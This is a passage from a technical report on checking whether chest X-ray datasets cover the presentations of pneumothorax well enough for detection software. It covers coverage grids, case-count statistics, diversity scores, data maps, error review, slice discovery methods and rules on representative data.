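| Large, elsewhere, upright | 0 (empty) | 14 (thin) | 0 (empty) | 3 (thin) |
| Large, elsewhere, lying | 31 (thin) | 124 | 5 (thin) | 29 (thin) |
| Total | 473 | 527 | 89 | 111 |

The dataset has 1,000 training entries, but only seven of its 16 cells reach the minimum, a phenotype coverage of 44%. The software is meant for untreated patients, many of them lying down, and all four cells for untreated patients lying down fall below the minimum. Together, these four cells hold 105 training patients and 15 test patients.

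Only nine patients in the training set combine all four features: a small pneumothorax, air away from the top of the chest, lying down and no drain. Checking one feature at a time would have missed this shortage because the number for each feature looks adequate. The set has 444 entries for small pneumothoraces, 244 with air away from the top of the chest, 415 for patients lying down and 473 without a drain.

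A presentation whose cell is empty may be impossible, rare or simply missing from the dataset, and a radiologist has to decide which. For example, the grid should keep a cell for a large pneumothorax away from the top of the chest. Air normally rises in an upright patient, but a walled-off pocket can form anywhere, and the only large pneumothorax that the Tokyo software missed was one of these.

Mimics need their own counts, here again invented:

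| Images without pneumothorax that show | Training patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Skin fold, patient lying down | 85 | 9 (thin) |
| Emphysema with large air spaces | 140 | 22 (thin) |
| Chest drain, lung fully expanded | 61 | 4 (thin) |
| Air under the skin | 33 (thin) | 3 (thin) |
| Edge of the shoulder blade across the lung | Unknown | Unknown |

If the software raised false alarms on three of the nine skin folds in the test set, its specificity for them would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 88%. With an interval that wide, the developer could not tell whether skin folds were a minor problem or a serious one.

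### When the cells multiply

Every new feature multiplies the number of cells. Adding pleural effusion, air under the skin and emphysema as yes-or-no features turns 16 cells into 128. Splitting those by sex and by three X-ray machine makers gives 768. The 1,000 training entries would average 1.3 per cell, and nearly every cell would have few entries.

One compromise is to check every pair of features but not larger combinations. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 full combinations but only 45 pairs. Each pair has four combinations, which makes 180 counts to check. In the invented grid, checking the pair "lying down" and "no drain" is enough to find the shortage in the test set, but not to find that only nine patients combine all four features.

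Another is to merge cells according to what would happen to the patient if the software missed the pneumothorax:

| Merged group | Likely consequence of a miss | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drain, upright, small | Often none, but the pneumothorax may grow | 222 | 43 |
| No drain, upright, large | The patient may go without a drain they need | 146 | 31 |
| No drain, lying, small | Danger if the patient is on a ventilator | 47 (thin) | 6 (thin) |
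| No drain, lying, large | Possibly life-threatening | 58 | 9 (thin) |
| Drain in place | Usually little, since staff already know | 527 | 111 |

The merged grid is small enough to report in full, and it separates untreated from treated patients. But merging raised the training set's coverage from 44% to 80% without adding any patients. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list used to calculate it, and the coverage of two datasets can be compared only if both use the same list.

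Developers would do well to use the full grid to search for training cases and the grid merged by consequence to report sensitivity. Air at the top of the chest and air near the diaphragm may call for the same treatment, but they look different, and a network that has learned one may not recognise the other. Merging also hides the empty cell for large walled-off pockets in a group of 146.

### How many patients are enough

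If a phenotype occurs in a share *f* of patients, the chance that one patient lacks it is 1 − *f*. The chance that all *N* patients lack it is (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*fN*) when *f* is small. For a phenotype present in one patient in 50,000, the results are:

| Patients in the dataset | Expected cases | Chance of no case |
|---|---|---|
| 30,805 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 150,000 | 3 | 5% |
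| 500,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

The first row is the number of patients in ChestX-ray14. Using its 112,120 images instead would put the chance of no case at about 11%, a fifth of the correct figure. A single case is also of little use for training. To be 95% sure of at least 50 cases, the developer would need about 3.1 million patients.

The formula needs a value for *f*, which is unknown for a phenotype that nobody has described. The Good-Turing estimate does not need *f*. It estimates the unseen share, meaning the chance that the next patient has a phenotype absent from the dataset, by dividing the number of phenotypes seen exactly once by the number of observations. If radiologists describe 400 pneumothoraces and 12 of the descriptions occur only once, the estimated unseen share is 12 / 400, or 3%.

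If any one of the 400 patients is set aside, the other 399 include the same phenotype unless that patient is one of the 12 whose phenotype occurs only once. So 3% of patients would have been new. The estimate holds only for further patients from the same source. It fails if the radiologists count images instead of patients, because a unique phenotype in a patient with five X-rays would be counted five times. It also depends on how finely they describe the phenotypes, since a coarse description has fewer rare categories.

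In the test set, the number of cases in a cell limits how precisely sensitivity can be estimated. If the software detects nine of ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% (by the Wilson method, which works for small numbers). If it detects 90 of 100, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%. Even if it detects all ten cases in a cell of ten, the lower limit is 72%.

The number of cases required also depends on how hard the phenotype is to detect. Measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 cases, and to within 5 points about 140. Measuring a sensitivity near 45%, the figure for small pneumothoraces in Tokyo, to within 10 points takes about 95 cases. The faint phenotypes therefore need the largest test cells, but they have the smallest in the invented grid.

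### Where the counts come from

The easiest source to use is metadata, which the hospital's computers store with each image. It usually covers age, sex and view. It is less reliable on position, because an antero-posterior image does not prove that the patient was lying down; many intensive care patients sit propped up in bed. PadChest has a separate code for antero-posterior images taken with the patient lying down, which makes that part of the grid easier to fill. According to Garbin and colleagues, CheXpert does not record which machine took each image, so nobody can check its coverage of scanners.

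Metadata almost never includes size or the place of the air. These have to come from the reports or from the images.

#### Language models that read reports

Language models can now extract details of each finding from reports at scale. In *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 read each sentence of the MIMIC-CXR test reports twice and recorded the finding, whether it was present, how certain the radiologist was, its severity and its location. The two readings agreed on name, presence and location for 82% of the findings. Most disagreements were about location, and exact agreement on location rose to 92% after fixed rules settled cases such as an unstated side. An expert checked 50 findings on which the readings agreed and left 48 unchanged.

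Two readings by the same model can share a mistake, so their rate of agreement is a rough upper limit on accuracy. When a report did not state the side, the team counted both sides, which suits training a network but would inflate the counts in an audit grid.

Labelling models make more errors when a report's wording is uncertain. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, trained small language models to label findings as present, absent or uncertain and to quote the sentence that supports each label. "Uncertain" was the weakest category for every system they analysed by category. In 200 reports from the National Institutes of Health, their best model gave the correct label with adequate evidence for 81% of the findings that were present, but for only 12.5% of the uncertain ones. A prompted model with 24 times as many parameters reached 11% on the uncertain findings. Radiologists are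 most likely to hedge about faint findings, so these errors probably fall mainly on cells that already have few examples.

An alternative is to count each uncertain report as a fraction of a case. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024) converts phrases that express uncertainty into ranges of probability, with "possibly" at 35% to 65%. Forty reports of a "possible small pneumothorax" would then count as 14 to 26 cases.

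A developer can also correct the counts for known extraction errors. If the model marks 60 reports as describing a small, untreated pneumothorax, 80% of those are right, and it finds 60% of all such reports, the true number is about 60 × 0.8 / 0.6, or 80. Estimating those two rates requires a sample of reports that people have read by hand. Ilse and colleagues checked their labels for tubes and lines against 115 hand-read samples and measured an F1 score of 0.94. This correction can't account for a pneumothorax that the radiologist never reported.

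#### Radiologists who read a sample

Radiologists can review a random sample of images for features that neither the metadata nor the reports contain. Suppose they review 200 of the 5,302 ChestX-ray14 images labelled with pneumothorax and find a small, untreated one in 12. The estimate is then 6% of the labelled images, or 318, with a 95% confidence interval from about 180 to 540. If a phenotype makes up 1% of the labelled images, a sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of containing none.

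A sample of positive images also gives no information about pneumothoraces labelled negative, or about mimics. The hand-made drain annotations for ChestX-ray14 have this limitation because, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, they cover 3,709 images, all with pneumothorax. The cell for a drain without pneumothorax therefore depends on a network's predictions.

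### Audits of real datasets

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, published a real pneumothorax grid, although their aim was to compare foundation models. They used 4,758 images from SIIM-ACR, a public collection in which radiologists outlined each pneumothorax. They divided the pneumothoraces into four equal groups by outlined area and recorded whether each image showed a chest tube:

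| Group | Average share of the image | Images without a tube | Images with a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 0.2% | 138 | 457 |
| Second quarter | 0.6% | 154 | 441 |
| Third quarter | 1.2% | 161 | 433 |
| Largest quarter | 3.3% | 173 | 422 |
| No pneumothorax | | 2,113 | 266 |

Tubes appear in 74% of the pneumothorax images and 11% of the others. A model that detected tubes perfectly and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.81 on this set.

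The models failed in the part of the grid with the fewest cases. For the smallest pneumothoraces with a tube, a simple classifier on MedImageInsight's features had a sensitivity of 96.7%. Li and colleagues found that none of the models did better than random guessing on those without a tube. Retraining the whole network raised MedImageInsight's sensitivity to 72.0%, the best result they highlight for that group. The models also outlined the smallest pneumothoraces badly whether or not there was a tube, which suggests that the high scores came from detecting the tube rather than the air.

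Too few examples can explain only part of this, because the largest and smallest quarters have similar numbers of images without a tube (173 and 138). With five-fold testing, each model also trained on only about 88 of those 138 images and was tested on about 28, too few to train it well or measure its performance precisely.

The grid divides cases by size into four equal groups, so it can never reveal that a size range is missing. If the collection had no pneumothorax under 1 cm, its smallest quarter would still hold 595 images. Developers should instead use fixed limits in centimetres, which would show the gap.

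Other parts of the grid cannot be filled. The copy of SIIM-ACR tested in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) lacks age, sex and view data, and its annotations cover only pneumothorax. It is one of the best public sources for pneumothorax size, but without view data it is one of the worst for patient position.

The labels may be wrong in ways that change the counts. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists review the labels on a subset of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images, and the radiologists disagreed with a substantial share of them. A cell with 60 patients could therefore hold fewer than 60 true cases, so a developer should check the labels before treating the cell as full.

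*PadChest-GR* shows that even a careful dataset can have very few cases for its more detailed labels. It has 208 images labelled "pleural effusion", but only four with a loculated (walled-off) effusion and two with miliary opacities, which are scattered tiny spots that can be a sign of tuberculosis. These are too few to measure sensitivity because one image can change the result too much, as in the CXR-LT 2026 challenge, where a single positive image decided a score.

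Some audits compare a sample with the collection it came from. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) took its X-rays from the first two parts of a large archive for convenience, then compared them with the full dataset. The proportions of men and women matched closely, but the selected patients were younger by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be three to four years if the standard deviation were 17 years. The check covered only the variables on file, so it could not show whether the sample had lost any phenotypes.

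### Documenting what a dataset contains

Few developers have time to audit a public dataset themselves, so they rely heavily on what its creators publish. A datasheet answers a standard set of questions about how a dataset was created, what it contains and what it is suitable for. The one that Garbin and colleagues wrote for CheXpert gives some of the counts needed to check coverage. Among the 19,448 images labelled with pneumothorax, 11,676 also have a positive label for a support device, 6,691 for pleural effusion, 1,050 for a fracture and 146 for pneumonia. The training set has three infants, 328 adolescents and no listed children aged 2 to 12, and Garbin and colleagues warn that models trained on it may perform poorly on children.

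The datasheet is less useful for the cells that matter most. It implies that 7,772 pneumothorax images have no positive device label, but reports can omit devices, so the number of untreated cases is probably lower. It gives no counts by size, location or patient position because the labels do not record them. The standard datasheet questions cover whether the sample represents the larger population and how this was checked. The answer gives the hospital, dates and selection rule, but not whether the sample is representative.

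Shorter records can omit the counts. RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset sample* (2025) is a structured card for a version of the dataset that researchers used to study bias by race and sex. Its entry for missing information refers readers to other sources for detailed subgroup counts.

An international group published the STANDING Together recommendations in December 2024 after consulting several hundred people. They set out what such documents should contain. Dataset creators should state which groups of people are present, which are missing and what biases are likely. Developers who use the data should identify the groups at risk of harm and report performance for each. The recommendations are voluntary. They deal mainly with groups of people, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnicity, so creators could follow them closely and still include no X-rays of untreated pneumothorax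 in patients lying down.

### Rules on representative data

The US regulation for software that prioritises radiology images (21 CFR 892.2080) comes close to requiring a grid. The test data must include enough cases from important groups, such as those defined by associated diseases or by how the image was taken, to estimate performance in each group with a confidence interval. The regulation does not list the groups for pneumothorax or set a minimum number of cases, so the manufacturer proposes them and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the proposal.

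FDA's broader recommendations are still in draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, dated January 2025 and marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", would recommend that manufacturers explain how their data represent the intended patients and report results for subgroups. It includes an example of a model card, a short public summary of this kind of information. Even a final version would not be binding, but the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, says the agency increasingly expects validation across representative populations.

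An FDA agenda includes the final version on its B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that AI was among the guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The document therefore still appears to be a draft in late 2026.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about data. Software that detects pneumothorax counts as high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for such systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the patients concerned. It also requires developers to identify gaps in the data and say how they will address them, which is close to requiring a coverage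 audit.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to as late as August 2028. Either way, the duties do not yet bind manufacturers in late 2026. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies and requires clinical evidence for the intended purpose and patients, but it has no specific rules for training data.

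None of these rules defines what "representative" means for a phenotype. Most readers would accept a manufacturer's dataset as representative if it matched a hospital's patients by age, sex and ethnicity. As the four invented datasets in the previous section showed, even a perfectly representative sample can have very few examples of a rare phenotype. Regulators who want to know whether software detects small pneumothoraces in patients lying down would have to ask specifically about that combination of finding and position.

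### What the list leaves out

The fundamental limit of schema completion, according to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, is that a list contains only what its author thought of. If the author omits an important subgroup, the audit will not reveal failures in it. For example, the ChestX-ray14 schema had 14 findings but no entry for chest drains, and the problem came to light only when a radiologist reviewed a network's mistakes.

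The invented grid also has no entry for tension pneumothorax, which may need treatment within minutes. Patients with it are scattered among the "large" cells, so software could miss every one of them and still detect other patients in every cell. Seah's team separated these patients in its test of Annalise CXR because the team used a longer schema.

Lists can also go out of date when a new kind of drain or a new disease appears. A hospital that starts treating more patients at home may see presentations that used to be uncommon in its emergency department. Longer lists also take more time to fill in. If a radiologist needs two minutes to complete the grid for each patient, the 1,200 entries in the hypothetical training and test sets take 40 hours, and a second reader doubles that.

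A developer can limit the harm from an incomplete list by involving intensive care doctors and radiographers, who will think of cases that a radiologist working alone may not. The list can also include an "other" entry, where readers describe in their own words whatever fits no cell. The Good-Turing estimate needs the descriptions that occur only once. If that estimate stays at 3% after several hundred patients, the list is still too short. Once the system is in use, the developer can add a row for each serious miss.

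The objection is strongest against a list used alone. A list can include presentations that the dataset lacks, which methods that search the dataset for unusual groups of images cannot find. If the dataset contains no large walled-off pneumothorax in an upright patient, only someone who already knows that such patients exist will notice the gap.

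## Finding gaps without a list: diversity scores, clustering and error review

Some methods find gaps without a list by starting from the images or from a model's mistakes. Diversity scores measure how varied a dataset is. Developers use error review and clustering to look for groups of patients on whom a model does badly, and can then count how many such patients are in the training data.

### The Vendi score

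Ecologists often measure a habitat's diversity by its effective number of species, which is high when many species are equally common and close to 1 when a single species dominates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts this idea to datasets that have not been sorted into categories.

To compute the Vendi score, the developer first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical images and 0 for two that have nothing in common. Applying it to every pair of *n* images gives an *n* × *n* similarity matrix. Dividing this matrix by *n* gives eigenvalues (λ) that are never negative and add up to 1. If the images fall into groups, with identical images within each group and nothing in common between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the dataset. The Vendi score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy, exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

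Suppose a dataset has three X-rays. A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and C has a similarity of 0 to both. The eigenvalues are 0.600, 0.333 and 0.067, the entropy is 0.307 + 0.366 + 0.181 = 0.853 after rounding, and the score is e^0.853, or 2.35. Other sets of three give these results:

| Three X-rays | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| A and B identical, C unlike both | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 1.89 |
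| A and B similar (0.8), C unlike both | 0.600, 0.333, 0.067 | 2.35 |
| All unlike each other | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.00 |

The Vendi score would be 1 for any number of copies of one X-ray, whereas the effective-number formula for class weights depends only on the number of images.

The Vendi score depends on the quality of its similarity function, and it gives little weight to anything rare. For example, the PadChest training set has 86,460 images, 306 of them with a pneumothorax. If the pneumothorax images were all identical, the other images were all identical, and the two groups were entirely dissimilar, the score would be 1.02. Removing every pneumothorax image would lower it only to 1.00.

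*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) addresses this with a family of scores, (Σ λ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)), in which a lower order *q* gives rare items more weight. The original score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. With *q* at 0.1, the imaginary PadChest set scores 1.65, so losing the pneumothoraces would be obvious. In real data, a low-order score also rises when images of the same kind vary more, so an increase may reflect differences in patients' build rather than new phenotypes.

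### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance compares two sets of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the version now in common use, the Fréchet Inception Distance, to judge programs that generate images. A network called Inception, trained on everyday photographs, turns each image into an embedding. The method then summarises each set by its average embedding μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers in the embedding vary and how they vary together. The squared distance is

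‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If each embedding were a single number, this would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two sets with averages of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 would be 1 + 1 = 2 apart.

Averages and spreads are also insensitive to rare cases. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a phenotype that lies ten standard deviations from all the others, an extreme difference. Removing those images changes the squared distance by about 0.0025. A new scanner that shifted every image by a tenth of a standard deviation would change it by 0.01, four times as much.

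A network trained on photographs may also miss what matters in a medical image. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) replaced such a network's embeddings with 464 standard measurements of brightness and texture. On MRI and CT images, the resulting distance agreed better with how well other models performed on the same images.

### The Copenhagen study

Few researchers have checked whether a dataset with a better diversity score trains a better chest X-ray classifier. Sourget and colleagues tested this for pneumothorax using the PadChest dataset. They set aside 20% of the frontal images for testing and built five training sets from the rest: all patients, women only, men only, and one set from each of the hospital's two scanners, made by Philips and Imaging Dynamics. They trained the same type of network from scratch five times on each set and calculated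 eight diversity scores, three of which are shown in the table. A lower Fréchet distance means the training images are more like the test images.

| Training set | Pneumothorax images | Vendi score, edge directions | Vendi score, Inception | Fréchet distance to test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (86,460 images) | 306 | 28.49 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women (42,823) | 110 | 27.46 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
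| Men (43,625) | 196 | 21.94 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| Philips (43,047) | 270 | 23.50 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics (43,413) | 36 | 23.29 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The Vendi scores rank the training sets differently from each other and from AUROC. The men's set has the lowest score based on edge directions but the highest AUROC, while the Philips set has the highest Inception-based score but the second-lowest AUROC. A third version, based on raw pixels, gave the full set of 86,460 X-rays a score of 2.96, equivalent to about three distinct images. None of the image or metadata scores that need no reference set had a rank correlation with AUROC above 0.4.

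The Fréchet distance did better, with a rank correlation of 0.7 by the figures in the table. A text score based on the meaning of the reports reached 0.8, but all five sets scored 0.52 to two decimal places, so their ranking depended on smaller differences. Neither result is strong evidence. Five sets can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of them give a correlation of at least 0.7, so a random order would reach that about 12% of the time. With eight scores tested, one or two high values are unsurprising.

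The Fréchet distance also needs the test set as its reference, so it measures how closely the training images match the test images. A developer with a sample of a particular hospital's X-rays could use it to choose between two archives for that hospital. It does not measure how varied an archive is in general.

A network trained only on men had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.796 for one trained on everyone, despite having 110 fewer positive training images. Even on women, the men-only network scored 0.812, compared with 0.802 for the full-set network and 0.771 for one trained only on women. The test set had only 77 pneumothoraces, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, larger than the overall gap of 0.017 between the men-only and full-set networks. The result is therefore weak evidence of another case in which more data did harm.

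### The scanner shortcut

Adding the second scanner's images looks like a success in the table, since the AUROC is 0.652 with Philips images alone and 0.796 with both. Results for each scanner separately give a different picture:

| Training set | AUROC on Philips images (74 positives) | AUROC on Imaging Dynamics images (3 positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Both scanners | 0.636 | 0.525 |
| Philips only | 0.607 | 0.666 |

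Adding Imaging Dynamics images to the training data hardly helped on Philips images, and on Imaging Dynamics images the network did worse than one trained without any. Philips images in the training set were about 7.6 times as likely to show a pneumothorax as Imaging Dynamics ones (270 of 43,047 compared with 36 of 43,413), so the network could lower its loss by recognising the scanner, as networks do with hospitals.

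The shortcut also raises the AUROC on the test set, where 74 of the 77 pneumothoraces come from the Philips scanner. A program that recognised the scanner and ignored the lungs would have an AUROC of about 0.73. The shortcut probably accounts for most of the gap between the AUROC of 0.796 overall and 0.636 or less on each scanner.

It also weakens the case for the Fréchet distance. The three training sets with both scanners have shorter distances and higher AUROCs than the two sets with one scanner. The distance may have reflected little more than whether the network could learn the shortcut.

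### Data maps

Sourget and colleagues noticed the scanner problem with data maps, which show how a network's predictions for each image change during training. After every pass through the data, the developer records the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The average of these probabilities is the image's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. An image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.82 and a variability of 0.12, so the network learned it quickly. One with 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has a confidence of 0.12 and a variability of 0.04, so the network never learned it. Unlearned images stand out when the two numbers are plotted for the whole dataset.

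The method's inventors plotted training images, but the Copenhagen team plotted test images to see how training on one group affects another. When the team trained the network on everyone, three pneumothoraces stood apart on the plot because the network had low confidence on them. They were the only three pneumothoraces from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. When the team trained on Philips images alone, the network scored those three better. The thousands of images without a pneumothorax also separated by scanner, so the pattern does not rest on three patients alone.

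A data map takes almost no extra computation, because the network produces the scores anyway. An image can have low confidence because its phenotype is rare, the finding is faint or the label is wrong, and someone has to look at it to decide which.

### What a radiology resident counted as diversity

The team also interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of variety because manufacturers process images differently, which changes the texture. The resident thought sex and place of residence mattered mostly as clues to how likely a disease is. Disease severity seemed unimportant to the resident when collecting chest X-rays, because the images are too imprecise to show small differences or small findings such as tumours under 2 cm, and doctors use them to make a diagnosis more or less likely. The presence of several diseases in one patient seemed a more important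 kind of variety.

This is a reasonable account of how radiologists use X-rays, but it is a poor guide to what detection software needs. In the Tokyo study, the software detected almost every large pneumothorax but fewer than half of the small ones. A training set with only large cases would give a network no examples of the small ones it most often misses. The resident has a point about occult pneumothoraces, which give a network nothing visible to learn from.

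One interview is not enough to establish what radiologists think. The study also covers only one hospital's dataset and one finding, with five training sets and 77 test cases. Its networks did worse than classifiers built on a pretrained model have done on PadChest.

In *Beyond Size and Class Balance*, Couch, Arnaout and Arnaout (2026) reached a more favourable result with a related score, which estimates the effective number of distinct image-label pairs. They drew hundreds of subsets of 64 to 1,024 images from each of seven medical datasets, trained a network on each subset and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Across all seven datasets, the score explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 54% for class balance and less than 40% for size.

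The score's advantage almost disappeared on the one chest X-ray dataset, which has four classes including COVID-19. The score explained 70.7% of the variation and class balance explained 70.3%. Class balance and size together explained 83.3%, more than the score and size together (71.4%). The similarity function compared images pixel by pixel and rated nearly all of them alike, so the score contained little information beyond the label counts.

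### Reviewing a model's errors

Even a good diversity score would not show which patients are missing. In error review, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call error auditing, a radiologist compares a model's missed cases and false alarms with a sample of its correct results, looking for a feature that is more common among the errors. Someone then labels that feature across the whole test set so the developer can measure performance on images with and without it.

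Comparing missed cases with detected ones helps show whether a feature common among the misses could explain them. If 30 of 40 missed pneumothoraces are in patients lying down, but so are three quarters of the detected ones, position does not explain the misses. Labelling the whole test set matters because an impression from 40 images may be wrong.

Error reviews uncovered the chest-drain problem in ChestX-ray14 and the skin folds behind most of the false alarms in Tokyo, without anyone having to predict either problem. But the reviewer has to notice a pattern, and rare groups seldom produce enough errors to form one. If a phenotype accounts for 2% of a model's misses and a radiologist reviews 50 of them at random, there is about a 74% chance that the phenotype appears once or not at all. The review also depends on the test labels. If both the radiologist's report and the software missed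 a small pneumothorax, it isn't counted as an error, so nobody will look at it again.

### Clustering and slice discovery

Clustering can automate part of the search for gaps. Oakden-Rayner's team grouped the embeddings of all the test images in one class using *k*-means. This method places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The team tried two to five clusters, ignored any with 100 images or fewer, and looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates.

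For pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Clustering could therefore have pointed a radiologist to the problem without any drain labels. It failed on the limb X-rays. The network did worst on degenerative joint disease, but this subgroup made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference too small for anyone to notice.

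Later programs for this task are called slice discovery methods, a "slice" being a group of images with something in common. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, describe the usual steps:

1. Turn every test image into an embedding, using the classifier under test or a separate model.
2. Compress the embedding to fewer numbers, which makes clustering easier.
3. Cluster the images.
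4. Rank the clusters by how badly the classifier does on them, and have a person inspect the worst and best.

Their own version ranks clusters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the correct answer, which is 1 for an image with the finding and 0 for one without. If the classifier gives two pneumothoraces scores of 0.9 and 0.3, their Brier score is (0.01 + 0.49) / 2, or 0.25. Unlike sensitivity, the Brier score does not depend on a threshold.

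The team wanted to explain why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Earlier researchers had ruled out breast shadows as the cause. After looking at the best and worst clusters on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, the team returned to chest drains as a possible explanation. They found that the classifier gave higher scores to images with a drain, for both sexes and with or without a pneumothorax.

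Among the CheXpert images hand-labeled for drains, about half of those with a pneumothorax showed a drain, for both men and women. Among those without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men's images and 14.7% of the women's showed one. A program that detected only drains would therefore identify pneumothorax with an AUROC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. On a test set with equal drain prevalence in both sexes, the performance difference between men and women was no longer significant.

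Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than measuring a gap close to zero, and the team noted that other diseases also differed between the clusters. Non-experts made some of the drain labels. But the explanation is specific and fits the rest of the evidence on drains, and it would change the remedy. A developer who saw only the gap between the sexes might collect more X-rays of one sex, which would not remove the link between drains and the label.

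The same search also found a previously unreported shortcut for atelectasis. The team labelled 100 images from each of four clusters for heart-monitor cables. Among images without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the cluster where the classifier did worst and 10% of the cluster where it did best. Among images with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the worst cluster and 99% of the best. The classifier had apparently learned to treat cables as a sign of atelectasis. The team needed 400 labels to find this, whereas labelling cables across a full dataset would have taken many thousands.

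### Tests against known gaps

These discoveries show that clustering can work, but they don't show how often it fails. To measure that, researchers plant a fault in a classifier and check whether the method finds the affected images. The usual measure is Precision@10. As *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines it, the researcher takes the ten images most typical of each discovered cluster, counts how many belong to the affected group and keeps the highest count. A Precision@10 of 0.6 means six of the ten images in the best-matching cluster belong to that group.

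In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted three faults in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR images. They then used Domino, a slice discovery program that clusters images by their embeddings, labels and predictions together. Each figure is an average over up to 100 repeats. The last column is the share of all misclassified images that belong to the planted group, which is the share an auditor would find without clustering.

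| Planted fault | Images only | Metadata only | Images and metadata | No clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax: training data link support devices with healthy chests | 0.567 | 0.538 | 0.638 | 0.472 |
| Enlarged heart: very few positive side views in training | 0.621 | 0.909 | 0.761 | 0.301 |
| Any finding: 30% of positive frontal images mislabelled | 0.667 | 0.364 | 0.687 | 0.672 |

Clustering helped most with the missing side views, but a simple count would also have found that gap because the view is recorded in the metadata. For the pneumothorax shortcut, which is closest to the problem in this report, clustering on images raised the share from about five in ten to six in ten. Clustering made no difference for mislabelled images.

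The test was also easier than an audit of a real system. The planted group made up 20% of each test set, and the researchers reported the cluster that matched it best, but an auditor could not tell which cluster that was. Even at 20%, more than half of the metadata-only runs with mislabelled images produced no usable cluster. Results improved when the researchers raised the share to 30%. Pneumothorax appears in about 5% of MIMIC-CXR's frontal images, and any one phenotype appears in far fewer.

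The program also compared the words in the reports of misclassified and correctly classified images. It picked out "tube" and "line" for the device shortcut, and "portable" for the mislabelled frontal images, because portable (bedside) images are frontal. Such words could save a radiologist time, but only where reports exist.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added artificial marks to CheXpert images, including a hospital tag in one corner, so that the marks predicted an enlarged heart. Although Domino had no information about the marks, the classifier's accuracy on Domino's purest clusters was about the same as on the real marked and unmarked groups. These marks were much more conspicuous than a pleural line.

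On unaltered images, the team found some clusters with accuracy below 60%, while most were near 90%. No group defined by sex, age or other recorded features had accuracy that low. The worst clusters may be real hidden subgroups, but nobody knows what their images have in common. The clustering also used the classifier's own predictions, which can by itself produce clusters with low accuracy. If a cluster contains only images that the classifier scores near 50%, about half its answers will be wrong whatever the images show.

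Clusters may also fail to match groups that doctors would recognise. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared clusters of CheXpert images with groups defined by recorded features such as age, sex and view. Clusters based on images alone had a purity of 0.31, meaning that about a third of the images belonged to the largest known group in their cluster. The paper's alternative method, which predicts the recorded features from the image after calibration on a small labelled sample, reached 0.55. Someone must name the features first, so, like a list, the method can miss groups that nobody thought to include.

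### Phenotypes that form no cluster

All the clustering methods work only if the embedding places the difficult cases near each other and away from the rest. Training a network on a single pneumothorax label does not require it to separate small cases from large ones, or air at the base of the chest from air at the top. If the network misses a small pneumothorax entirely, that image's embedding will probably lie among those of healthy lungs.

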